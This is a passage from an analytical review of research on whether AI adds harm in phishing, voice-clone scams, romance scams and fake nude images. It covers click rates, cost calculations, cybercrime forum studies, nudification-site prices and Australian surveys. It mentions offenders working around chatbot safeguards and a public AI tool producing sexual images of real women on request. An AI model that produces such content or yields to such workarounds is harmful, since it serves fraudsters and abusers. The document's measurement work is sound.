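| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, but for the other rates in the table it divides by emails delivered.

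AI authorship made no detectable difference for generic emails. However, the comparison is flawed because the two emails had different pretexts. The AI-written email was an invitation to a survey, while the hand-written one was a password-reset request much like those in the university's earlier training, so staff may have recognised it. Still, the result agrees with Bethany and colleagues' study of 9,129 people at another university, which Czybik and colleagues cite as finding that AI-written emails could match human ones.

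Personalisation made a large difference, and a person did it better than the AI. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes looking up each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email, and drew more than twice the AI's 10% click rate. Allowing for the small group, the true rate for the hand-written emails is probably between 17% and 34%, still well above the AI's. The AI's emails cost about $0.03 each, which affects the number of attempts more than their quality.

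The AI tied with the experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment but clearly lost to them in Braunschweig, where the human side was stronger and the AI side weaker. The Braunschweig researcher wrote to each person individually. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading commercial models of 2024. The findings that "AI matches experts" and "experts beat AI" therefore partly reflect which people and models each team chose.

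The small models also made poor use of long profiles. Czybik and colleagues grouped recipients by the length of their AI-written profiles. Recipients with short profiles clicked 12.7% of the time and those with medium profiles 12.1%, but those with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time. The emails based on long profiles kept fewer of the concrete details, which may have made them less convincing. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, but they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails, so caution probably explains only part of the drop.

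### "Almost triples", 2.4 times and 1.8 times

Accounts of this experiment give different multipliers. According to the abstract by Czybik and colleagues, personalised AI emails almost triple the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, has "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text. The paper's numbers show which comparisons could produce each figure.

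| Figure | Comparison | Click rates |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost triples" | Personalised AI against generic emails (AI only, or all) | 10.0% against 3.7–3.9% |
| 2.74 times | All personalised emails, including the hand-written ones, against all generic emails | 10.8% against 3.9% |
| 2.4 times, on the news page | Personalised AI against generic emails written by hand | 10.0% against 4.1% |
| 2.4 times, in the paper | Personalised emails written by hand against personalised AI | 24.2% against 10.0% |
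| 1.8 times | Personalised AI against generic, only among people with a web presence | 10.4% against 5.9% |

The two figures of 2.4 are easy to confuse. The one on the news page is AI's advantage over generic phishing, while the one in the paper is the human writer's advantage over the AI.

The last row, from the paper's detailed breakdown, is the fairest estimate of what the AI's personalisation achieved, because the headline figures compare different people as well as different emails. The AI could only personalise emails to people it could find on the web, while most people who received generic emails had no web presence. The generic emails had a click rate of 3.6% among people without a web presence and 5.9% among people with one, possibly because some accounts in the first group were barely in use.

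Czybik and colleagues had anticipated this problem and randomly assigned 600 people with a web presence to receive generic emails. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked, compared with 330 clicks among the 3,177 people who received AI-personalised emails. The click rate was therefore 1.8 times as high with personalisation, with a 95% interval from about 1.25 to 2.5. AI personalisation did increase clicks, but this like-for-like comparison doesn't support a near-tripling.

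If we assume for now that harm is proportional to clicks, we can use these ratios to estimate r, the harm that an offence would have done by older methods as a fraction of the harm it did with AI. For a gang that would otherwise have sent generic emails to the same people, r is 5.9/10.4, or about 0.56, in the Braunschweig data. For a gang that would otherwise have employed a skilled writer, r is 24.2/10.4, or about 2.3, so each email does less harm with AI than without it. The results from Heiding and colleagues give an r of 0.2 for the first gang and 1 for the second. No experiment can give a single r for "AI phishing", because r depends on which kind of offender has adopted the tool.

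### Cloned voices

Telephone fraud has a different human baseline, because a caller has to speak and respond in real time. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. The caller was one of six AI voice systems for some participants and a human for others. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said that they would or might comply. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and occasionally slightly higher.

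The highest compliance rate, 36%, was for a cloned voice of a relative in distress. That can't all be credited to the cloning, since a human caller asking for a charitable donation reached almost 33%. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured. Heiding and colleagues found no sign of superhuman persuasion, so they conclude that the main present risk of AI calls is the economics of automation. However, participants only said what they would do, and "might" counted as compliance. They were also listening to recordings for a survey, so they didn't feel the fear that a call about a real relative could cause.

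Other experiments have tested whether people can tell cloned voices from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time. Researchers had previously reported that people judged AI-generated faces to be more human than real ones, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find this effect with voices.

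For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people and AI systems recorded the same scam scripts, so the comparison isn't confounded by differences in story, as it is in some of the email experiments. The 22 listeners did worse than chance at telling human from AI voices in 16 excerpts, partly because they often mistook human recordings for AI. Their low accuracy therefore doesn't show that they trusted the AI voices. They may have distrusted all the voices, in which case genuine callers would also have trouble being believed.

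The right comparison for scams that clone a relative's voice is hard to construct. Few criminals could ever imitate the voice of a stranger's daughter, but they could claim to be her and blame a bad line or tears for sounding odd. An experiment on the marginal effect of cloning would therefore have participants hear the same story in either the cloned voice or an unfamiliar one, and compare how many agreed to pay. Comparing the clone with a real recording of the daughter would not measure that effect, because the fraudster never had her help.

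More realistic tests exist, but each lacks part of that design. *It Really Worked!* staged scam calls with the cloned voice of a relative or friend and a caller ID that the recipient trusted, but it had only 14 participants, in seven pairs, and studied their experiences rather than comparing success rates. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, which predates modern voice cloning, ran ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know they were being studied. A faked caller ID significantly increased the number who gave away their Social Security number. Faking a caller ID needs no AI, so its effect belongs in the pre-AI baseline, and an analyst who attributes the effect of a familiar number to a cloned voice will overestimate the effect of the clone.

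### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and a language model, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (four people).

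Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so differences in how trusting people are cancel out. The volunteers also scored the AI higher for overall trust, by a margin that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.007). The app result is less certain, because its p-value depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. The p-value is about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the gap may also reflect which app people wanted.

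The experiment's main weakness is its human comparison group, people from a university who did the chatting as part of their normal work after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scam workers have months of practice and, since many are victims of trafficking, a desperate motive to succeed. But real workers also manage dozens of conversations at once, and attentiveness was one of the AI's strengths. The volunteers sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". The experiment shows that an AI can beat a novice at building trust over a week, but not whether it can beat a professional.

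The experiment also had no group of people working with a chatbot, which is the relevant comparison for a fully automated scammer when measuring from a post-AI baseline. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily for tasks such as translating messages or drafting replies. Senior staff in these operations take over when it is time to extract the money, so even a perfect AI companion would replace people only in the earlier stages.

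### From a click to a loss

Nobody lost money in these experiments, so Heiding and colleagues estimated what a click is worth to a criminal using marketing data, in which between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. They valued a successful attack at $136. With a click rate of 54%, the average loss per email is $0.44 at the lowest conversion rate, $1.72 at the median and $5.78 at the highest. The highest estimate is about thirteen times the lowest, a far larger gap than any between AI and human writers.

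This gap in knowledge may also make comparisons between groups unreliable, because a click may not be equally dangerous in every group. Someone who clicks on a password-reset email expects to type in a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation expects to read about a conference and may stop when a login page appears. If people who clicked on Braunschweig's generic password email had gone on to type their passwords three times as often as people who clicked on the personalised AI emails, the generic email would have collected more passwords per thousand delivered, despite drawing fewer than half as many clicks.

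The two email experiments also did not fully test whether messages would get past spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their messages from its filter. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged one email out of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues left recipients' filters on, but they toned down or dropped generic emails that the filters had blocked in pilot tests. The filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. Real spam would have done worse than the generic emails' 12% click rate, so AI's practical advantage over spam is probably larger than the click rates suggest. That advantage could shrink as defenders adopt AI too. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from their experiment and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the same 51.

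The participants also differ from typical victims. Heiding's volunteers were probably easier to fool, because they had told the researchers their field of study and were expecting emails about it. The employees in Braunschweig had just received a warning and training materials, which probably made them harder to fool. These differences may account for much of the gap between 54% and 10% for personalised AI emails, and neither figure can be used to predict how often a pensioner or an accounts clerk would be fooled. The ratio between two groups in the same experiment should generalise better than the rates, although a warning might protect people against one kind of email more than another.

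The models in these experiments are also out of date. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and another team, summarised by Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while the best human ones reached 79%. In the later experiment, AI and experts tied. The experiments had different participants, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the AI's emails also needed less editing in the later one. Heiding and colleagues would have sent 25% of them unchanged in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Much stronger models have been released since, and repeating the Braunschweig experiment with one of them would probably narrow the human lead.

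There is little reason to treat hand-written emails as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do with theirs. Seven minutes of one researcher's time is a modest standard, and a stronger model could find more and write better.

### Fakes that deceive nobody

All these experiments define quality as the power to deceive. This makes sense for fraud, since a target who sees through the email keeps the money, but it can fail completely for sexual images. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it in a group chat with a caption saying that an app made it, every viewer knows the picture is fake. The girl still has to sit in a classroom with people who have looked at it, and her distress can be serious.

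If an experimenter asked viewers to sort real nudes from fake ones, this picture would have a success rate of zero, and the harm calculation would wrongly put its harm at zero too. If success means only that the picture exists, deception becomes one of several things that can make a case more severe. It matters a great deal if an employer believes the picture is real, but hardly at all if the audience is classmates who watched the boy make it.

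Realism may still matter when nobody is deceived. A lifelike image might humiliate its subject more than a clumsy collage of her face on another body, because it looks like her and is harder for viewers to forget. If so, AI tools have made each case more severe by making the pictures more realistic. But a crude picture seen by everyone at school could do more damage than a flawless one on a single phone. Researchers can't ethically test the effect of realism with a randomized experiment, because they would have to make sexual fakes of the participants.

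The distinction also affects the choice of safeguards. If every image generator put a visible, unremovable "made with AI" label on its pictures, an extortionist who threatened to pass off a fake as real would lose much of his leverage. The label would make no difference to the boy in the group chat, because his caption already said the picture was made with AI.

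## Cost, skill and access: who can now do what

A tool that deceives people no better than older methods can still add harm by increasing the number of attempts. Commentators often attribute such increases to "lower barriers", a phrase that covers three different changes. Each message or picture may take less money or working time to make. Making one may also require less skill. Finally, a ready-made tool may become easier to get, so that someone with no skill can find and use it within minutes.

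Cost, skill and access are separate obstacles to making fake nudes, and a method can remove one but leave another. Anyone can download a free photo editor, but making a convincing fake with it takes practice. Someone who makes fakes on commission supplies the skill but charges for it, and the customer has to find this person and admit to a stranger what he wants. An open-weight model makes pictures for almost nothing, but running it takes some technical ability and a good enough computer. A website that does the whole job for a few cents removes all three obstacles.

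Each change also affects a different group of offenders. Lower costs mostly help people who already offend in volume. A lower skill requirement enables people who wanted to offend but couldn't, and easier access reaches people who had no plan to offend, such as a boy who sees an advertisement and has a classmate's photograph on his phone. The share of harm that would have happened anyway, d in the attribution formula, is probably highest where only the cost has fallen and lowest where access has become easier. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of AI and fraud, treated workload, money and skill as separate difficulties that a language model could ease.

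### When an attempt pays for itself

An offender who wants money will make an attempt only if he expects to gain more from it than it costs him:

p × G > c + k

Here p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success, and c is the cost of the content, such as a message. The term k covers everything else, including finding the target, moving the money and risking arrest.

The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues supplies values for c. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they report that researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, or $17 at an assumed $30 an hour. Their automated tool did the same work for about four cents. Having a person check and correct the AI's work took under three minutes and added about $1.34. The table shows the share of emails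 that must succeed to break even, if each success is worth the $136 they assumed.

| How the offender makes the email | Content cost | Success rate needed with no other costs | Success rate needed with $1 of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $17.00 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| AI draft, checked by a person | $1.38 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| AI alone | $0.04 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

If 54% of recipients click and the median share of clicks leads to a payment, about 1.3% of emails succeed. At that rate, the hand-written email loses a lot of money, the checked email makes money only if other costs are very low, and the fully automated email makes money in both columns. Content is already so cheap that reducing its cost further hardly matters. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of generating an email at $0.002 to $0.004, but using that figure instead of four cents would lower the last number in the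 table by only about 0.03 percentage points.

The $17 is much less certain than the four cents. Heiding and colleagues timed the manual work on only four targets. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated 590 minutes for 112 people, or about five minutes each, and the researcher in Braunschweig took seven. The wage matters just as much. At $3 an hour, 34 minutes of work would cost $1.70, just under the $1.72 an average email would bring in. Where labour is that cheap, some of this fraud may already have been worth doing by hand.

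A fraudster without AI can also send one email to everyone, as the experts did in the same experiment. Half an hour's work spread over 1,000 recipients costs less than two cents each. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience. AI therefore has almost no cost advantage when one email would suit everyone, and its advantage is greatest when recipients need different ones.

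The four-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the tool, estimated at $16,120. An offender with 10,000 targets would pay $1.61 per target for development, but one with 100 targets would pay $161, far more than writing by hand would cost. Offenders with few targets therefore gain little from cheap generation until somebody else builds the tool and lets them use it.

### The bottleneck after the message

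Writing messages accounts for only part of the cost of a fraud. Suppose a gang spends $100 on each completed fraud, with $20 going to writing messages and $80 to finding victims, keeping them talking and moving their money. If AI makes the writing free, the gang still pays $80, so it can complete 25% more frauds on the same budget, however fast or cheap the language model is. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, under which speeding up one part of a job can save no more than that part's share of the total.

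The limit is stricter if the gang has only enough bank accounts to receive 50 payments a month, because it will then complete 50 frauds a month with or without AI.

This argument is consistent with the break-even table, in which content accounted for nearly the whole cost, because the two describe different frauds. At a success rate of 1.3%, hand-written emails at $17 each would cost about $1,340 per success, and each success would bring in only $136, so few people would have run that fraud. The frauds that flourished before AI, such as bulk phishing, already had cheap content, so AI reduces their costs only slightly. AI can have a larger effect by making other kinds of fraud profitable for the first time, provided that k is also low.

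The bottleneck argument is weaker when AI also helps with the later stages, such as chatting with victims for weeks. It is also weaker if better messages bring in victims who are less likely to drop out halfway, because the gang then wastes less of the $80.

Image abuse usually involves little work besides making the picture, so automating that step can remove most of the effort. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate already knows his victim, has no money to move, and can share the picture in seconds in a group chat he already belongs to. If making the picture took 95% of the effort, a tool that eliminates that work cuts the total to a twentieth. Extortion with a fake nude is different because the offender still has to collect a payment.

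### The evidence from cybercrime forums

If producing content had been the main bottleneck in online crime, offenders should have changed how they work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of this change in offenders' conversations, using the centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years.

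A search for AI-related words found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers then read and coded about 3,200 of them. The researchers drew 600 of those at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. A language model picked the rest because they appeared relevant to AI-assisted programming. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. For the revision, the team added data up to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

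The random samples were essential because the threads selected by the language model gave the impression that forum members talked about little except programming with AI. Such threads were a small part of the whole, so an analyst who had read only the model's selections would have overestimated the change.

Hughes and colleagues found little disruption. Beginners were very interested in chatbots sold as criminal versions of ChatGPT, but mostly speculated and asked for free access. Few described any success, and ready-made scripts remained more useful to them. Skilled programmers saved time, largely on ordinary programming. From January 2026, AI-assisted programming became normal on the forums, but it worked well only for people who already had the skill. Many who finished a project complained that they couldn't make money from it.

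AI made more difference to schemes that were already automated and earned very little per unit, such as filling websites with text for advertising revenue or running large numbers of fake social media accounts. Some romance scammers also adopted it, a few to talk to more people at once and others to make a small number of conversations more convincing.

The most likely explanation is that the skill barrier had fallen long before generative AI. Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to rent or copy most of the technical parts of their work, so the pre-AI baseline already included ready-made tools for people who couldn't program. The dull work of administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into spendable money remained hard. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion before 2026 of AI agents taking over that work. In the newer data, agents mostly handle routine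 administration and run bots.

Some of the romance scammers thought AI had made their business worse. They said people had become wary of automated chat or were turning to chatbots for company. Some moved back to personal conversation and advised one another to charge more for it. These complaints aren't measurements, and they come from people with something to sell. If they are right, though, AI has reduced some older fraud, a spillover that the attribution formula leaves out.

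Forum posts are limited evidence. The archive covers communities that anyone can join, so it includes little about organised gangs or invitation-only groups. The forums would not have revealed the daily use of ChatGPT that scam insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. People who have found a profitable method also have reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful method would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. That is a good argument for software, which people can sell to one another, but a weaker one for a fraud that works only while few people know of it. Posts also can't show how many victims there were, how much they lost, or what the offender would have done without AI. The data stop in July 2026, and the models have improved since.

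Cybercrime forums are an even poorer guide to image abuse among acquaintances, because a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no reason to join one.

### Specialist adaptation and tools that work "out of the box"

Hughes and colleagues make a distinction that is useful for understanding image abuse. Some harm requires a specialist to retrain a model or work around its safeguards. Other harm is available "out of the box" because a public tool will do what an untrained user asks, as Grok did with photographs of real women in early 2026. Specialists can cause severe harm and sell the results to others, but the number of specialists limits the volume of harm in a way that doesn't apply to a public tool.

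In a 2023 forum advertisement, a specialist offered fake nudes at $1 each, or $75 for 90. The researchers who found the advertisement think customers paid because mainstream tools refused and most people could not get past the safeguards without help. Later evidence from the forums also supports this. From late 2024, members complained that methods of getting around chatbots' restrictions were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. A safeguard that a determined person can defeat may still prevent a good deal of harm if most potential offenders aren't determined.

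Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such services as a measure of how well safeguards work. The price could rise because specialists were finding the work harder, but also because demand had grown. It could fall because more sellers had entered the market, or because a mainstream tool had dropped its safeguards and taken the specialists' customers. To interpret the price, researchers would also need the number of sales, which sellers don't publish.

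### Prices and reach in the nudification market

A *nudification tool* lets people without specialist skills turn a clothed photograph into a fake nude. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, distinguish the AI models that produce such images from the apps and websites built on them. Better models improved the pictures and lowered the cost, but it was the apps and websites that opened the technology to people with no technical knowledge.

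Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. The automated services required no skill and charged an average of $0.31 per image, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The one service that used human labour charged $20. Nineteen of the 20 websites specialised in images of women.

Two years later prices were much the same. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports typical charges of $0.10 to $0.50 per image, after one to five free images. That is about 98% less than the $20 service charged, but little changed from a post-AI baseline, and the Telegram bot of 2020 was already free. A new model released today can therefore add little harm by making fake nudes cheaper, though it could still add harm by making them more realistic or by making the ability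 available to people who had never looked for it.

Access has changed more than price. The institute's researchers found 181 websites that let users make sexualised pictures or videos from photographs of real people. Together the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had 9 million. Of the 163 sites that people in Britain could open, two checked that users were adults, 61 asked visitors to click a button confirming their age, and 100 did not ask.

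These numbers give a rough idea of reach, but they don't count offenders or victims. A person who visits three sites may be counted three times, and some visitors leave without making anything. The count also includes general image editors and face-swapping sites that lack safeguards, whose users may have had harmless purposes.

In an earlier count cited by the institute, the research company Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a single month in 2023. The newer figure of 40 million is two thirds higher, and the newer count of sites is five times as large. Part of the increase may come from a wider search, because the two teams searched in different ways and included different kinds of site.

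For the ten largest sites, 52% of visits were direct, which usually means that the user knew the address or had saved it. Another 25% came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites and under 4% from social media. The social media share still amounted to 5.8 million visits in three months, mostly from mainstream platforms such as YouTube and X. In 2017 a newcomer had to find a specialist community and learn from its members, but by 2026 an ordinary search was enough. In March 2026 the institute's researchers could also easily find such apps in the Apple and Google app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

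Freelancers sell related services on mainstream sites as well. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large marketplace for freelance work and found that 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. This could reflect rapid growth, but it could also reflect regular removal of sellers, since 87.6% of the offers broke the marketplace's rules. Regular removal would leave mostly recent arrivals even in a market that isn't growing. Many of the offers were aimed at people who sell adult content online, so not all of them involve abuse.

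### From celebrities to private people

Older tools needed many photographs of a person to depict them, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Newer tools need only one. If needing many photographs protected private people, they should now make up a larger share of targets.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of particular people. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Private individuals appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Of the 16,876 requests, 74.75% were for images of private individuals.

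The 4.7% and 55.8% figures come from sites with different rules. The marketplace in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets, whereas the 4chan board sets no such limit. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a forum that also requires targets in its section for fakes to meet a test of fame. A researcher who counts targets on such a site will find celebrities regardless of whom offenders want to target.

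Older evidence from a venue without that rule points to a much smaller shift. In the 2020 poll of the Telegram bot's users, 70% said they wanted images of private individuals, close to the share of requests for such images on 4chan six years later. A poll and a count of requests aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that many users wanted pictures of people they knew as soon as a tool could produce them. A proper test would follow one venue with unchanged rules over several years.

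The 55.8% is also uncertain. Cui and colleagues used an AI system to separate celebrities from private people, and it classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 44% or as high as 68%. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, which includes people whose only public role is a popular account. The percentage also counts items rather than people. The celebrity items covered 2,700 individuals, an average of about four items each, while private people typically appeared in only a few. Counted by person, the private share would probably be higher.

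Two details fit the idea that technology widened the choice of targets. Videos, which users could now make from one photograph, showed private people more often than still images did (60% against 53%). By contrast, forum members shared models for making sexual content of one specific person, which take many photographs to make, and almost all of these depicted female celebrities. Models of specific people are not limited to celebrities, however. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people, with nearly 15 million downloads in total, and some depicted Instagram users with few followers.

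The targets of deepfakes are still overwhelmingly women. They made up 96% of the people depicted by the models that *Deepfakes on Demand* analysed in detail. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied a site where users offer rewards for custom AI content and found that 289 of 321 requests for deepfakes targeted women. Most of those requests were not explicitly sexual, so the figure describes demand for deepfakes in general.

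### Does a lower price mean more offences?

A fall in price adds offences only if it changes what people do. Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e stays constant, a fall in price from P₀ to P₁ multiplies the number of purchases by (P₀/P₁)ᵉ.

For the fall from $20 to $0.31 per image, the last column gives the share of images that customers would have bought at the old price, assuming that everyone switches to the cheaper service. If all images do equal harm, this share is d.

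| Elasticity | Images bought for every 100 at the old price | Share that would have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 152 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 283 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 803 | 12% |
| 1 | 6,452 | 2% |

At an elasticity of zero, the cheap service only saves existing customers money and causes no marginal harm. At 0.5, nearly nine in ten of the images are new. Determining which row is right requires observing demand as the price changes, so a snapshot of prices and visitor numbers isn't enough. Assuming a constant elasticity over such a large price drop is also a simplification. Demand must level off eventually, since someone who readily pays 31 cents for a picture won't buy many more at 10 cents.

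At the same elasticity, cheaper content increases fraud far less when content is a small part of the total cost. In the earlier example, free messages cut the cost of a completed fraud from $100 to $80. If fraud responds to that total with an elasticity of 1, the number of frauds rises by 25%, whereas the number of fake nudes in the table rises about 65-fold.

Effort, embarrassment and fear of being caught deter people, as price does, and a website can reduce all three without charging less. The 4chan board gives some idea of how much demand remains when there is no charge. Many providers there work for free, yet Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests to a response. Their method misses some responses because it depends on recognising faces, but thousands of requests probably went unanswered. Most of the people asking lacked the skill to make the images themselves. It is unclear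 why they didn't use a cheap website. They may not have known of one, or they may have wanted better pictures or enjoyed the audience.

Requests also rose sharply when the most prolific provider opened new threads, and Cui and colleagues conclude that active providers create demand. Some requests may have come from people who would otherwise have asked in another thread or waited a few days, so the rise may overstate the number of new offences. Still, 61 regular providers produced about a fifth of all the material, which suggests that people able to make it were still scarcer on this board than people willing to.

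Even a well-measured elasticity would not be enough to estimate the number of victims, because a customer can spend his savings on more pictures of the same person. If a man who once bought a single fake of a colleague now makes 50, there are 50 times as many images but no additional victims.

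## Image abuse: have AI tools added victims or replaced older methods?

Researchers testing for displacement have to count victims as well as images. If AI only replaces older methods, the share of cases involving AI should grow while the number of victims stays about the same. If AI adds offences, the number of victims should rise, unless something else lowers it. To tell the difference, researchers need to ask the same question before and after the tools spread, as they have in Australia.

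### The same question in 2021 and 2026

Walsh, Mathews and colleagues report the earlier figures, from a national study of child maltreatment, in *Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization*. Between April and October 2021, interviewers telephoned 3,500 people aged 16 to 24 and asked whether, before they turned 18, anyone had used the internet or a mobile phone to share sexual images of them without their consent. Of these, 7.6% said yes. Stable Diffusion was released about a year later, so this is close to a pre-AI baseline, although a few automated tools already existed.

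In March and April 2026, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 the same question for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, and 6.4% said yes. Of those, 26% (95% interval 17% to 35%) said at least one incident had involved AI, so AI-involved sharing had happened to about 1.7% of the whole sample. The last two columns of the table multiply the published percentages in this way.

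| | 2021, all cases | 2026, all cases | 2026, no known AI | 2026, AI-involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Girls | 10.9% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Boys | 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Victims who didn't know whether AI was involved count as "no known AI", so the true AI share is probably higher. But the follow-up question covered any use of AI, including a faked voice or a chatbot, so some of the 26% may have had a real photograph shared by someone who used AI for another part of the offence.

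The overall fall of 1.2 percentage points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.3. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop among girls, but it could explain the rise among boys.

### Displacement, a real decline, or a different sample

Displacement would explain why so many victims report AI although the total has not risen, but it can account for only part of the change. If offenders replace an older method with AI, their offences should move from the "no known AI" group to the AI-involved group. The share of young people reporting abuse without known AI was 2.9 points lower in 2026 than the total share reporting abuse in 2021, yet only 1.7% reported AI. At least 1.2 points of the fall must have another cause, unless offenders switched to fakes that they never shared or that their targets never discovered. The gap is larger among girls,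 where the share fell by 4.9 points and only 1.5% reported AI.

Part of the fall between the 2021 and 2026 surveys comes from the age of the people surveyed. In 2021, 34.7% of victims said the first incident had happened when they were 16 or 17. Most of the 2021 respondents were adults who had already passed those ages, but a 16-year-old respondent has not. If the 2026 sample was evenly divided between 16-, 17- and 18-year-olds, the ages reported in 2021 imply that its members would have reported about 90% of the cases they would eventually report. Adjusting the 2021 figure of 7.6% to match gives about 6.8%, so age alone could explain two thirds of the fall.

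The surveys also reached people differently. The 2021 interviewers called random mobile numbers, while the 2026 respondents belonged to an online panel and filled in the questionnaire themselves. People tend to disclose more when no interviewer is listening, which should have raised the 2026 figure. But the panel company sent 39,196 invitations and got 1,894 usable responses, under 5%. Cubitt and colleagues weighted the responses to match the population by age, sex and location, but this can't correct for victims being more or less willing than non-victims to join a panel or finish a survey about sexual abuse.

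Image sharing may also have declined for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better moderation or more caution about sending nudes. To help test this, we can use another question from both surveys, which asked whether an adult had ever contacted the respondent online or by phone to talk about sex or request sexual images. The share who said yes fell from 17.7% to 11.3%, and adjusting for age lowers the earlier figure only to about 16.7%. In 2026, only 8.6% of these victims reported any use of AI. Replacement by AI therefore can't explain much of the fall of about a third, so either such approaches have become rarer or the online panel contains fewer victims. Cubitt and colleagues consider their estimates to be in line with those of 2021 after allowing for sampling differences. This is reasonable for image sharing but hard to accept for solicitation, where the two intervals are far apart.

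If the unknown cause also reduced image sharing by a third, the 2026 figure without AI would have been about 4.6%. The survey found a rate of 4.7% for cases with no known AI use. On this calculation, AI has not replaced older methods, and the 1.7% who reported AI use are in addition to a shrinking number of cases involving older methods. The close match is partly luck, because the margins of error are wide and the pattern fits girls better than boys, whose solicitation rate did not fall. The perpetrators also differ. In 2021, strangers made up 86.7% of the adults who solicited children, whereas most of the people who shared images were adolescents the victim knew. A platform that got better at keeping unknown adults away from children would do little to stop classmates from sharing images.

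Still, the calculation suggests that a flat total does not prove displacement. The total could stay flat because AI took over older offences, or because it added new ones while the older kind declined. It is therefore compatible with almost any value of d in the attribution formula, where d is the share of AI-involved harm that would have happened anyway.

### What a lifetime question about sharing can miss

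Both surveys measured lifetime prevalence up to age 18, which changes slowly. If 1.5% of teenagers who have not yet been victims become victims at each age from 13 to 17, about 7.3% will have been victims by 18. If a new tool doubles the risk at age 17 to 3%, lifetime prevalence rises to 8.7%, an increase of only about a fifth.

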